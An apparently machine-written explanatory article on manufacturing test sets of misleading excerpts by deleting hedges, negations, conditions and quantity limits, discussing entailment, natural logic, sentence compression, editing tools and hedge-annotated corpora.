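# Synthetic test sets of misleading excerpts made by deleting hedges, negations, conditions and quantity limits

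## What a misleading excerpt is and why test sets of them are manufactured

A misleading excerpt is text, taken or derived from a longer source, that supports a claim the source does not support. For example, a 1995 advertisement for the thriller *Se7en* quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman's phrase "a small masterpiece", which he had written about the opening credits. He gave the film a B−. A person or a language model can also produce a misleading excerpt by accident when shortening a source, because small words such as "may", "not" and "if" are easy to lose.

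Language models now answer many questions from snippets of retrieved text, so developers want software that can tell when a snippet no longer matches its source. To evaluate this software, they need a test set, a collection of items with known answers. Real misleading excerpts are slow to collect. It is faster to manufacture them by taking a sound passage, deleting a word or phrase that limited the original statement, and labelling the result misleading. No established benchmark of exactly this kind seems to exist. Researchers' knowledge of how to build one comes from related work on omitted evidence, edited negations, lost expressions of uncertainty, citation errors and benchmarks later found to have flaws.

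### Passage, excerpt and claim

Every test item has three texts. The *passage* (P) is the source text, with enough surrounding context to show what its author asserted. The *excerpt* (E) is a shorter text taken or derived from the passage. The *claim* (C) is the statement that someone uses the excerpt to support. The excerpt is misleading if E supports C and P does not. P fails to support C if a reader of P would have no good reason to infer C, even if P does not contradict it.

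"Supports" here means entailment. In logic, A entails B if B must be true whenever A is true. Language-processing researchers use a looser standard, on which A entails B if a typical reader of A would infer B. Consider a sentence from an imaginary review of drug trials:

> In adults over 65, the drug may reduce falls if taken daily, but most trials did not find fewer fractures.

A typical reader who is told that most trials failed to find fewer fractures infers that a few trials did find fewer. This doesn't follow logically, because "most" is still true if every trial failed to find them. It makes sense for test sets to use the looser standard of what readers infer, because a misleading excerpt does harm through what people conclude from it.

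Some other faults look similar. A fabricated quotation contains words that never appeared in the source. A false attribution puts real words under the wrong name. An insufficient excerpt is the reverse of a misleading one, because P supports C but E alone does not. Insufficient excerpts are very common. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 222 clinical questions to fourteen language models and asked for a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines behind every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Searching the same guideline sections for better quotations raised the figure to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poorly chosen quotations for claims that the guidelines did support.

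Quotations that mislead are much rarer, according to the one count available. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared seven systems, ranging from search-engine snippets to free prose with citations, on 480 questions. For each citation, paid annotators judged whether one could truthfully say "According to the source" followed by the claim. One system had GPT-4 build its answers out of word-for-word quotations. Of 1,383 citations sampled from that system, three failed for a reason the researchers could classify, and all three were quotations taken out of context. One would expect this, because when the words match exactly, a reader has only the context left to check. Among 1,435 citations from three other systems, the published percentages imply seven more such cases.

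One of the three concerned the right to property under India's constitution. The answer quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", which came from an exam question that asked students which of several statements were correct. The statement is true, but the excerpt is still misleading because the page listed it only as an option to consider, without asserting it. The definition depends on whether the source supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true.

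The count of three is probably too low. A citation passed if it supported at least one point in the sentence, so a quotation could distort another point and still pass. Many of the sources were also snippets of about 1,000 characters, so a qualifier further down the page could have gone unnoticed.

### Answering from excerpts, and checking against the passage

Misleading excerpts are a particular hazard for systems that answer a question in parts. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025) describes a simple version. For the question of whether Mars or Venus has more moons, a language model writes separate sub-questions about each planet. The system retrieves text for each sub-question, pools the results, ranks them against the original question and keeps the top ten. A language model then writes the answer from those ten pieces. On HotpotQA,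 a set of questions that each need two or more sources, the method raised a word-overlap score for the answers from 31.3 to 35.0 out of 100. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a more elaborate design in which a lead agent divides the question, sub-agents read web pages and summarise the evidence, and another agent merges the summaries. The agent that writes the final answer works largely from other agents' notes.

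Suppose someone asks such a system whether the drug would help a 70-year-old avoid a broken hip. The system splits this into "Does the drug reduce falls?" and "Do falls cause hip fractures?" One component returns "the drug may reduce falls if taken daily", and another returns a line from an orthopaedics page. The component that writes the answer combines them and recommends the drug. Each step is reasonable given its inputs, but the first excerpt omits the clause about fractures from the same sentence, so the component that writes the answer never receives it.

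In an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020), participants judged claims about a film review one step at a time, from subclaims or quotes, without seeing the review. *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* reports that this could separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, because false claims tended to need an implausible step. A good misleading excerpt is a problem for this method because the step from excerpt to claim looks plausible.

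A *context-comparing detector* checks an excerpt against its source. It takes the claim (C), the excerpt (E) and the source passage (P), and judges whether E supports C and whether P does. It flags the excerpt if E supports C but P does not. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a similar check for claims that software has extracted from a text. Its example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The check restores the missing context, gathers evidence separately for the claim with and without that context, and compares the verdicts.

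*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026) describes a working system that has part of this machinery. The system collects evidence of which hospitals use which products. If a quotation names only one side of the relationship, a model call reads the entire web page, decides whether the page supports the relationship, and copies out a sentence as proof. The model is not given the original quotation, so the quotation cannot influence its decision. Of the relationships the whole pipeline kept, 94% were correct, but it discarded 29% of the correct ones. It was designed to work out who words like "we" refer to in testimonials, which is easier than noticing a missing "if".

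By contrast, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model that judged support only the question, the claim and the quotations. That suits their purpose of finding out whether a reader could verify a claim on the spot, but it cannot catch a misleading excerpt, which by definition passes that check.

### Cut quotations and silent deletions

A *qualifier* is any word or phrase that limits an assertion. A quotation can lose one because of where it starts or stops. "Reduce falls if taken daily" is an unbroken run of words from the drug sentence that starts just after "may". "Find fewer fractures" is another example. In a silent deletion, a writer removes words from the middle and closes the gap, as in "the drug reduces falls if taken daily".

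Software easily catches unmarked deletions inside a quotation. The checker in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) strips punctuation, converts everything to lower case and looks for the quotation as a continuous string in the source. "The drug reduces falls" fails this check, but "find fewer fractures" passes because it appears unbroken in the source, and string matching can't detect that it is misleading. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) had already acknowledged that quoting does not rule out cherry-picked evidence. Omissions marked with an ellipsis can be harder to catch than unmarked ones. The check that Zhang and colleagues used accepts an ellipsis inside a quotation, and a similar rule might well accept "most trials did … find fewer fractures".

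A test set of silent deletions is a poor model of a system that enforces exact quotation, but a better model of notes, summaries and paraphrased evidence, where nobody expects the words to match. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models lose a condition when they compress a text to a small fraction of its length. In each of its 1,364 test cases, one fact held only under a stated condition. The condition survived in 50.1% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini, 83.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.2% with Gemma-4-31B, although the models had worked examples of the task to follow. These figures do not separate notes that lost only the condition from notes that lost the fact too, and only the first kind would mislead anyone about that fact. Still, the losses occurred even though none of the source texts was long by current standards.

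Software that splits text into single facts for checking runs the same risk. *TriQua* (2026) has an error category for facts that have lost a condition or a word expressing possibility. Models can also drop text from quotations. When Duran and colleagues asked their model for one unbroken span, it joined two genuine pieces of the page and left out the text between them in about one quotation in eleven. The missing text was usually only a few characters long, but that can be enough to remove a word like "not".

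The drug sentence has room for each of the deletions that test-set makers can use. The table shows only the clause that changes.

| Deleted qualifier | Resulting excerpt | Claim it can now support |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge: "may" | In adults over 65, the drug reduces falls if taken daily | Daily use reduces falls in adults over 65 |
| Negation: "did not" | most trials found fewer fractures | Most trials found fewer fractures |
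| Condition: "if taken daily" | In adults over 65, the drug may reduce falls | The drug may reduce falls in adults over 65, however often they take it |
| Population limit: "in adults over 65" | The drug may reduce falls if taken daily | Daily use may reduce falls at any age |
| Quantity limit: "most" | trials did not find fewer fractures | No trial found fewer fractures |

Two rows needed a small grammatical fix ("reduces" for "reduce", "found" for "find"). The rows are not equally convincing. Everyone will agree that deleting the negation is misleading, but some readers would assume a normal dosing schedule and never draw the conclusion in the third row.

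### Why manufacture them, and what could go wrong

Test sets are manufactured mainly because natural examples are rare. At a rate of three in 1,383, a collector would have to check about 230,000 citations to find 500. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, make the same argument about hallucinations, the unsupported statements that language models produce: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to annotate. They instead had language models insert errors into sound material, producing about 42,000 pairs of sound and corrupted versions. Because they knew what had changed, they also had a record of where each error was. Deletion is even simpler, because a short program can do much of it.

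Making a test set also lets the experimenter choose the type of error. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) instructs a model to make a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports, using exactly one edit of a named type and keeping the facts, register and approximate length the same. The experimenter can then test whether a detector handles lost conditions worse than lost hedges. A collection of natural errors would rarely contain enough of each for this comparison.

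The first of two serious doubts about these test sets is whether the deletions really change the meaning. Suppose "if taken daily" is deleted and the excerpt is paired with the claim "The drug may help some people over 65 avoid falls". A reader of the full sentence would accept that claim too, so the deletion was harmless and the label "misleading" is wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that inserted errors give only an "illusion" of control over labels, because a model may fail to produce the requested error and the supposedly clean examples may contain errors of their own. Unlike a model, a program that deletes "if taken daily" will do so every time, but it can't determine whether the deletion changes the reader's conclusion.

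The other doubt is whether the edit leaves detectable traces. Deleting "did not" and correcting the verb turns the drug sentence into "the drug may reduce falls if taken daily, but most trials found fewer fractures", where "but" now joins two benefits. A detector could learn to look for such traces without reading the source passage. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, list these construction artifacts as a general risk of synthetic test data.

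Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 99.6% on HaluEval, a collection whose errors a language model wrote on request, but only 66–69% on collections of natural errors. (The score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found.) This gap should worry anyone planning to rely on manufactured errors, although other differences between the collections explain some of it. Half of HaluEval's items contain errors, against roughly 30 to 45% in the natural collections, which alone raises F1, and the texts also differ in length and subject. HaluEval's errors also weren't made by deleting qualifiers. Still, a score that close to 100% is a good reason to run the classifier again with the source text removed.

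## How deleting words changes a sentence, and how a test item is made

Deleting words can make a sentence stronger, weaker or false. The deletion can mislead only if the original sentence does not entail the shortened one. If it does, any claim that follows from the shortened sentence also follows from the original.

A deletion can be harmless even when the original sentence doesn't entail the shortened one, as the deletion of "if taken daily" showed. Checking for entailment rules out deletions that can't mislead, but whether any of the others misleads depends on the claim.

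### Upward and downward entailment

The effect of deleting a restriction depends on where it appears in the sentence. "Three trials in Norway found a benefit" entails "Three trials found a benefit". "Every patient over 65 improved" does not entail "Every patient improved", although both deletions remove a phrase that narrows a noun.

In *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, MacCartney and Manning (2007) explain the difference with natural logic, a system of inference that edits ordinary sentences step by step instead of translating them into formal notation. For words and phrases, x ⊑ y means that x is at least as specific as y. For example, "patient over 65" ⊑ "patient", because every patient over 65 is a patient. For whole sentences, x ⊑ y means that x entails y. The letter f stands for a sentence with a gap in it, such as "Every ___ improved".

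- The gap is *upward-entailing* if x ⊑ y guarantees f(x) ⊑ f(y). Putting a broader phrase in the gap preserves truth.
- The gap is *downward-entailing* if x ⊑ y guarantees f(y) ⊑ f(x). Putting a narrower phrase in the gap preserves truth.

Most positions in a sentence are upward-entailing. The downward-entailing ones include anything in the scope of "not", "no", "few" or "at most", the phrase after "without", an if-clause, and the noun after "every". Deleting a restriction makes a phrase broader, so the original sentence entails the result if the phrase is in an upward-entailing position, but not if it is in a downward-entailing one, where the result is a stronger statement.

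MacCartney and Manning give the example of a report that "no case of indigenously acquired rabies infection" had been confirmed in the past two years. The report does not entail "No rabies cases have been confirmed", which would be false if a traveller had brought the disease home or a case had occurred three years earlier. The two sentences share almost all their content words, so software that compares vocabulary is likely to accept the inference.

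One sentence can contain both kinds of position. In "Every patient over 65 improved quickly", deleting "quickly" is safe and deleting "over 65" is not. If both are deleted, the original and the shortened sentence don't entail each other, which is a good reason to make only one deletion per test item. Two downward-entailing positions cancel out when one is inside the other. "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport", so a program that treated every restriction after "nobody" as essential would label this deletion wrongly. A few words, including "most", create a position that is neither upward- nor downward-entailing. A claim about most Norwegian trials doesn't entail the same claim about most trials, or vice versa.

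*An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) added relations for sentences that exclude each other, which are needed to describe the effect of deleting "not" because the new sentence is neither broader nor narrower than the original. It is true exactly when the original is false. Deleting "former" from "former student" yields a description that cannot apply to the same person at the same time as the original, though many people fit neither. Deleting "alleged" from "alleged spy" yields a description with no logical connection to the original, because an alleged spy may or may not be a spy.

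Deleting some verbs also changes what a sentence claims. Without "permitted", "he was permitted to live" becomes the stronger "he lived". Deleting "possibly" also strengthens a sentence, because whatever happens must have been possible. Without "refused", "he refused to fight" becomes "he fought", which is incompatible with the original. A list of hedges and negations could easily omit "permitted" and "refused".

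| Deletion | Original | Result | Effect | Can it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The drug possibly prevents falls | The drug prevents falls | Stronger | Yes |
| Negation | The drug did not prevent falls | The drug prevented falls | Incompatible | Yes |
| Condition | If taken daily, the drug prevents falls | The drug prevents falls | Stronger | Yes |
| Restriction after a number | Three trials in Norway found a benefit | Three trials found a benefit | Weaker, so entailed | No |
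| Restriction after "every" | Every patient over 65 improved | Every patient improved | Stronger | Yes |
| Restriction after "no" | No trial in Norway found a benefit | No trial found a benefit | Stronger | Yes |
| Restriction after "most" | Most trials in Norway found a benefit | Most trials found a benefit | Neither entails the other | Yes |
| Restriction under two downward-entailing words | Nobody can enter without a valid passport | Nobody can enter without a passport | Weaker, so entailed | No |
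| "Former" | She is a former student | She is a student | Incompatible | Yes |
| "Alleged" | He is an alleged spy | He is a spy | Neither entails the other | Yes |

The two "no" entries in the last column hold for strict entailment, but readers also draw conclusions that a sentence doesn't strictly entail. Someone who sees "Three trials found a benefit" might assume that the trials took place in several countries, or that only three trials in the world found one. The Norwegian original gives no reason to believe either. If the standard is what a typical reader infers, even an entailed excerpt can occasionally mislead.

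Conversely, a deletion that the table marks as risky may change nothing. Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, found that adjectives do not always restrict the nouns they modify, and that the resulting entailments depend on context and common sense. Grammatically, deleting "little" from "every little baby" extends the statement to a larger group, but few readers would notice because most babies are little.

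MacCartney and Manning implemented their logic in a program, NatLog, which could in principle screen deletions automatically. On a set of textbook-style inference problems, the 2009 version answered 70% correctly, and 89% of its predictions of entailment were right. The 2007 version's most common error was to miss an entailment that did hold. This is the worse kind of error for someone building a test set, because it leaves harmless deletions in as candidates for the label "misleading". Such a program would be more useful for discarding safe deletions than for confirming misleading ones.

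NatLog also has a gap in how it handles hedges. MacCartney and Manning assumed that auxiliary verbs add nothing to meaning, so that "is sleeping" equals "sleeps" and "did sleep" equals "slept". That is sensible for "is" and "did", but "may" is also an auxiliary verb, and applying the assumption to it would make "may reduce" equal "reduces".

### Earlier work on shortening sentences

Researchers met these problems in the 2000s when they built programs that shortened sentences by deleting words, for summaries, subtitles and small screens. Such a program can keep or drop each word, so a sentence of n words has 2ⁿ possible shortenings. *Global Inference for Sentence Compression* (Clarke and Lapata, 2008) describes a program that searches for the highest-scoring shortening that satisfies a list of hand-written constraints.

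Let k(w) be 1 if the program keeps the word w and 0 if it drops it. For "not" and the word it modifies, Clarke and Lapata required

k(modified word) − k(not) = 0,

so the program had to keep both or drop both. Without this constraint, "troubled youth who don't have fathers" could turn into troubled youth who do. For ordinary modifiers the constraint was only

k(modified word) − k(modifier) ≥ 0.

The program could delete a modifier and keep the word it modified, but not the reverse. No stronger rule applied to "possibly", so the program could delete it. It could delete "if" only by deleting the whole clause. It always deleted text in brackets, where scientific writers often put the details of who took part in a study.

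Even the constraint on "not" is easy to satisfy in a misleading way. Take the drug sentence again:

> In adults over 65, the drug may reduce falls if taken daily, but most trials did not find fewer fractures.

The constraints allow a program to shorten this to "The drug may reduce falls". The shortened sentence drops "not" together with "find", as required, and so omits the disappointing result. The program's scoring might have favoured a different shortening. One of the three scoring methods gave extra weight to nouns and verbs in deeply embedded clauses. In "Mr Field has said he will resign if he is not reselected", it gave the most weight to the words of the if-clause and less to "Mr Field has said". That would help to preserve a condition but could lose the information about who was speaking.

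Clarke and Lapata also had annotators shorten 1,433 newspaper sentences and 1,370 broadcast news sentences by deleting whatever they thought superfluous while keeping the most important information. The published collection contains deletions that people chose to make, but it does not include claims, and anyone using it to build a test set would have to find the cases in which a qualifier was deleted.

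### The procedure, step by step

A test-set maker deliberately makes the meaning-changing deletions that Clarke and Lapata tried to prevent. The procedure below combines steps that different projects have used separately. The example deletes the negation from the drug sentence because that deletion requires every step.

1. Choose a passage. It should contain a qualified statement that its author actually asserts. Here the passage is the drug sentence and the paragraph around it, and the part to be quoted is "most trials did not find fewer fractures".

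2. Find a cue. A *cue* is the word that signals a qualifier. The drug sentence has several, including "may", "if", "most" and "not". This item uses "not".

3. Determine its scope. The *scope* of a cue is the part of the sentence that it affects. Here "not" applies to "find fewer fractures" and leaves "most trials" outside. The sentence means that a majority of trials failed to find fewer fractures. If "most trials" were inside the scope, it would mean only that a majority did not succeed, which is also true when the trials split evenly.

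4. Delete. Removing "not" gives "most trials did find fewer fractures".

5. Repair the grammar. "Did find" is grammatical, but it sounds like a reply to someone who doubted it. Changing it to "found" gives a more natural excerpt: "most trials found fewer fractures". Leftovers from a poor repair can give the item away to a detector.

6. Write a claim that the edited text supports. "In most trials, people who took the drug had fewer fractures" will do.

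7. Check that the passage does not support the claim. It doesn't, since it reports the opposite. The claim "At least one trial found fewer fractures" would fail this check, because a typical reader of the passage would infer that a few trials did.

8. Record the deletion. The record for this item would give the type (negation), the cue, its position in the passage, and the repair from "did find" to "found".

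9. Add an unedited partner. This is "most trials did not find fewer fractures", cut from the passage at the same points and paired with the same claim. It is not misleading, because it gives the claim no support.

The partner in step 9 is not enough, because a detector could tell the two items apart by comparing each excerpt with the claim, without reading the passage. A test set also needs excerpts that support their claims and are faithful to the passage, such as the unedited partner paired with the claim "Most trials found no drop in fractures".

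Step 7 is the most tempting to skip. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated training data by a similar procedure that left out step 7. Their program picked a random sentence from a news article, translated it into another language and back to get a paraphrase, and labelled both versions "correct". It then applied edits meant to change the meaning, such as adding or removing "not" or swapping names and numbers, and labelled every result "incorrect". The label depended only on the type of edit. The program did record where each sentence came from and where each edit was, as in step 8.

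Another step could have caused the opposite labelling error. To imitate the clumsy output of summarisation software, the program duplicated or deleted words at random in all the training sentences. Kryściński and colleagues describe no exception for "not", so a sentence could lose its negation and still be labelled "correct". This would be rare, and a few wrong labels matter less in training data than in a test set. The researchers labelled their test data by hand.

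*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a version of the missing check. GPT-4o first negated texts from existing collections. To pass a second round, each example had to reverse the original text's meaning and have the correct new label. These requirements are separate because an edit can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing the correct label, if the claim concerns a different part of the sentence.

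### Three kinds of editor

Steps 2 to 5 need an editor, which can be a word list, a set of rules for parsed sentences, or a language model. A word list is the simplest. The program deletes every listed cue, and anyone can read the list to see which words it will delete. Word lists work much better for some qualifiers than for others. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, used a word list that found 94% of annotated negations but only 66% of hedges, and had to make an exception for "if" where it means "whether".

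A list of cue words contains no information about their scope. Deleting "if" from "the drug may reduce falls if taken daily" produces "the drug may reduce falls taken daily", which is ungrammatical. The negation editor that Kryściński and colleagues used was only slightly more elaborate. It picked an auxiliary verb at random and either added "not" or removed an existing one, turning "Snow was predicted" into "Snow wasn't predicted". It would turn "did not find" into "did find" without changing it to "found".

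Rules that use a parser can do better, because a parser works out which words belong together. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, published a small tool that adds or removes negations. To remove a negation, the tool looks for a word the parser has labelled as one. If the negation is attached to a form of "do", the tool deletes both and puts the main verb into the right form, so "I didn't know what to do" becomes "I knew what to do". With other auxiliary verbs, it deletes only the negation. It should turn "did not find" into "found" without help, which covers steps 2 to 5 for the running example.

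The tool handles only negations attached to verbs, and Anschütz and colleagues list some cases that go wrong. From "I have not yet been there" it deletes "not" but leaves "yet". It may also expand the contraction in "She's determined" incorrectly, because "'s" could stand for "is" or "has". Such failures may be uncommon in simple prose. The rules in *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021), which insert negations, matched all but 31 of 930 sentences sampled from Wikipedia, though a rule that matches can still produce a bad sentence. The project also discarded sentences of more than 20 words when generating its data, and sentences with several qualifiers tend to be long.

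Parser rules are also the natural way to remove whole phrases. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) used them in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* to remove prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses and several kinds of modifier. Similar rules could remove "in adults over 65" or "if taken daily" in one piece. They could remove "possibly", an adverb, but would need an extra rule for "may", which is part of the verb.

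A language model can recognise qualifiers that nobody listed and rewrite the sentence around them. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic example in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, where they used GPT-3.5 to add qualifiers to plain sentences. Their prompt for negation explained how to produce four types taken from a standard grammar of English: negation of the verb ("is not flying"), absolute negation with words like "no" and "never", negation by prefix or suffix ("non-flying"), and negation by word choice ("grounded"). A word list would probably miss "grounded", and a rule that looks for negated verbs would certainly miss it.

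For hedging, the prompt asked for one version with a single hedging word and one with a phrase. GPT-3.5 kept using the same few expressions, so Truong and colleagues collected 134 words and 45 phrases from a set of annotated peer reviews and put a random one into each prompt. The list suits this purpose, but it would be dangerous to use as a list of words to delete. It includes "or", "say" and "like", which usually have nothing to do with uncertainty. It also includes "certainly" and "undoubtedly", and deleting those makes a statement weaker.

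This flexibility also lets a language model change things nobody asked it to change. In the published example, "a yellow and black plane" became "the yellow plane" in the version with a negated verb. When asked to hedge a sentence about job cuts at the bank UBS, the model dropped about half the content, including the size of the bank's loss. In another original sentence, the Red Cross had reported 400 dead and Mexican officials disputed this. The model's negation, "400 were not dead", does not contradict the original, which did not state as fact that 400 people had died.

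Truong and colleagues filtered out results that were more than 60 character edits, or roughly ten words, away from the original. Of 50,000 original sentences, 31,000 remained. The filter catches wholesale rewriting but can't detect a small change in the wrong place, since deleting "and black" removes only ten characters. Filters that look for the negation itself also miss some cases. In *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024), the program that checked whether a generated sentence contained a negation failed to recognise some prefixes and multi-word expressions. Such a filter discards good items, including the unusual ones that the language model was used to produce.

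| Editor | What it can find | What it tends to miss | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Listed cues, especially negations | Unlisted hedges, and where a phrase ends | Grammar, and sentences where the cue has another meaning |
| Parser rules | Negated verbs, whole phrases and clauses | Negation by prefix or word choice, and anything without a rule | Words that depended on the cue, such as "yet" |
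| Language model | Almost any wording | Variety, unless the prompt supplies it | Unrelated words and details |

Truong and colleagues conclude that diverse negations matter more than the number of examples. They used their sentences to train a text encoder, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. One of their tests uses pairs of contrasting queries, and the encoder must pick the right document for both queries in a pair. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The original encoder scored 8.1%, and training on the new sentences raised this to 40.6%. The same encoder trained on the collection Anschütz and colleagues had assembled scored 18.1%.

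This is weaker evidence about editors than it appears, because the two collections being compared differ in many ways. Only 2,110 of the roughly 17,350 negated pairs in Anschütz and colleagues' collection came from their rule-based tool, and most of the others came from an existing fact-checking dataset. The ranking also reverses on test items from that collection, where their encoder scored 69.4 and the newer one 55.7. An encoder does best on the kind of edit it was trained on, so a detector's score may depend heavily on whether the same editor made its training data and the test.

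The hedged sentences pose another problem for detecting lost hedges, because Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to place a hedged sentence close to its plain version and a negated sentence far away. This is reasonable if the aim is to teach it that "probably" changes a sentence less than "not" does. But a detector built on such an encoder would treat "the drug probably works" and "the drug works" as near matches, which is the mistake a misleading excerpt leads readers to make.

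Their sentences could still supply test items if the version with the added hedge served as the passage and the plain original served as the excerpt. The excerpt would then be an unedited sentence with intact grammar, but GPT-3.5 would have written the passage, so any oddities would be in the passage instead.

When a language model does the deleting, a simple program can check that it only deleted words. Every word of the excerpt should appear in the passage in the same order, apart from a short list of permitted repairs such as "found" for "did find". The check would catch any other substitution or addition, but it can't show whether the model deleted the right words. A sensible division of labour is to have a language model identify the qualifiers, parser rules remove them, and a person do step 7.

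*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) uses simple rules to add damage such as repeated sentences, and a language model to add contradictions and reversed causes. The language model also makes harmless rewrites that change the same number of sentences as the harmful versions (one, two or three). A test set made by deletion could do something similar by including excerpts that have lost an equally long but unimportant phrase. The original, unedited excerpt can't serve this purpose, because a detector might tell it apart from the misleading one just by noticing which had been edited.

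## Deleting hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", that shows a writer is not fully committed to a statement. There are several kinds of hedge, and the reader loses different information depending on which kind is deleted.

| Kind of hedge | Passage | Excerpt | What the reader no longer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | The drug may reduce falls | The drug reduces falls | That the effect is only a possibility |
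| Adverb | The drug probably reduces falls | The drug reduces falls | How likely the effect is |
| Weak reporting verb | The trials suggest that the drug reduces falls | The drug reduces falls | That this is an interpretation of limited evidence |
| Attribution | According to the manufacturer, the drug reduces falls | The drug reduces falls | Who is making the claim |
| Approximator | The drug reduces falls by about 20% | The drug reduces falls by 20% | That the figure is rough |

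A program can't just delete "suggest", because "the trials that the drug reduces falls" is not a sentence. It has to remove the whole introductory clause or substitute a stronger verb such as "show". Attributions vary more than the other kinds of hedge in how much doubt they convey. "According to the manufacturer" and "according to a review of forty trials" have the same form, but only the first gives most readers a reason for caution. Deleting an approximator such as "about" rarely matters, since people tend to treat round numbers as rough, but it does matter near a cut-off. If a passage says that "about 5% of patients" had side effects, it doesn't support the claim that the drug met a 5% safety limit.

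Hedges can be informative even when a language model writes them. In an experiment in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model answered questions partly from its own knowledge. Its answers were right 80% of the time when it expressed confidence, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". Answers with no such wording were right 59% of the time, so deleting "possibly" would make an answer look like one from a group that was right about twice as often. A Llama model showed the same ordering.

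### How annotators mark hedges

Test-set makers can take hedged sentences from existing collections in which linguists have marked each hedge and the words it applies to. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) became a model for later collections. Two linguists independently annotated more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts, and a third settled their disagreements.

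The annotators marked the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is the whole phrase "raises the question of", because none of its words expresses doubt alone. In "may indicate early reactive airways disease", "may" and "indicate" are separate cues, and the scope of "indicate" lies inside the scope of "may". A program that deletes only "may" leaves "indicate" as a hedge.

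Grammar mostly determines a hedge's scope. The scope of a modal verb runs from the modal to the end of the clause, so in the drug sentence it would be "may reduce falls if taken daily". The scope of a sentence adverb such as "probably" covers the whole sentence. So does the scope of "seems" in "The treatment seems to be successful", which means the same as "It seems that the treatment is successful".

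Vincze and colleagues annotated hedges and their scopes so that software collecting established facts could discard everything in a hedge's scope. A test-set maker can use the same annotations to delete only the cue and keep the rest of its scope. Sentences need more repair when the deleted cue is longer. For example, deleting "raises the question of" leaves the sentence about the bladder without a verb.

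The two linguists agreed less on hedges than on negations. When Vincze and colleagues scored one linguist's cues against the other's, F1 ranged from 78 to 84 for hedges and from 79 to 91 for negations, depending on the type of text. For the exact scopes of hedges in full-length papers, F1 was only 62.5.

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a 23-team competition that used part of this collection along with new material. A sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one cue. The best program for finding uncertain sentences reached an F1 of 86.4 on biology papers and 60.2 on Wikipedia. Finding the exact cue and scope was harder, with a best score of 57.3 on biology papers. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) raised the Wikipedia score to 70.2 in *You Should Probably Read This*.

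Wikipedia was difficult partly because its annotators were looking for "weasel words", which make a vague statement sound substantial. These include "some people claim" and "most", but also "clearly" and "obviously". The Wikipedia cues, like the hedge list that Truong and colleagues collected, would be poor words to delete.

The two halves of the competition also treated attribution differently. "It is claimed that" is a typical weasel phrase, but in a biology example, Farkas and colleagues count the statement that a molecule "has been reported to contribute" to the development of certain immune cells as factual.

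Detectors trained on these collections may not work on other kinds of text. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, trained one on the competition data and found it unreliable on articles about genetically modified crops. Two people labelled 200 sentences from those articles by hand, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for instance, about whether "more than" expressed uncertainty in a statement that cassava production had "increased more than threefold".

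### Cases that are hard to label

In "Patients may take the drug with food", "may" gives permission. Deleting it turns the permission into a description of what patients do, so a program that recorded the deletion as a lost hedge would be wrong. Many cues have a second meaning like this. Vincze and colleagues give the example of fly larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings, where "appear" expresses no doubt. They found that "or" expressed uncertainty in 98% of its uses in radiology reports, which often offer alternative diagnoses, but in only 9% of its uses in scientific abstracts.

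Word lists are an unreliable way to find hedges. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) describes a list that scored "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain because "never" and "absolutely" counted as emphatic words. The same list included "risk" as a hedge but omitted "may" and "I think". A program that deleted the hedges on this list would turn "the drug lowers the risk of falls" into "the drug lowers the of falls".

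Whether a test set deletes conversational hedges such as "I think" could matter a good deal for how well it imitates real summaries. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared Japanese video transcripts with their summaries. Conversational hedges were less frequent in the summaries, while formal hedges were slightly more frequent. A test set that deletes only formal hedges would miss the kind that became less frequent in these summaries.

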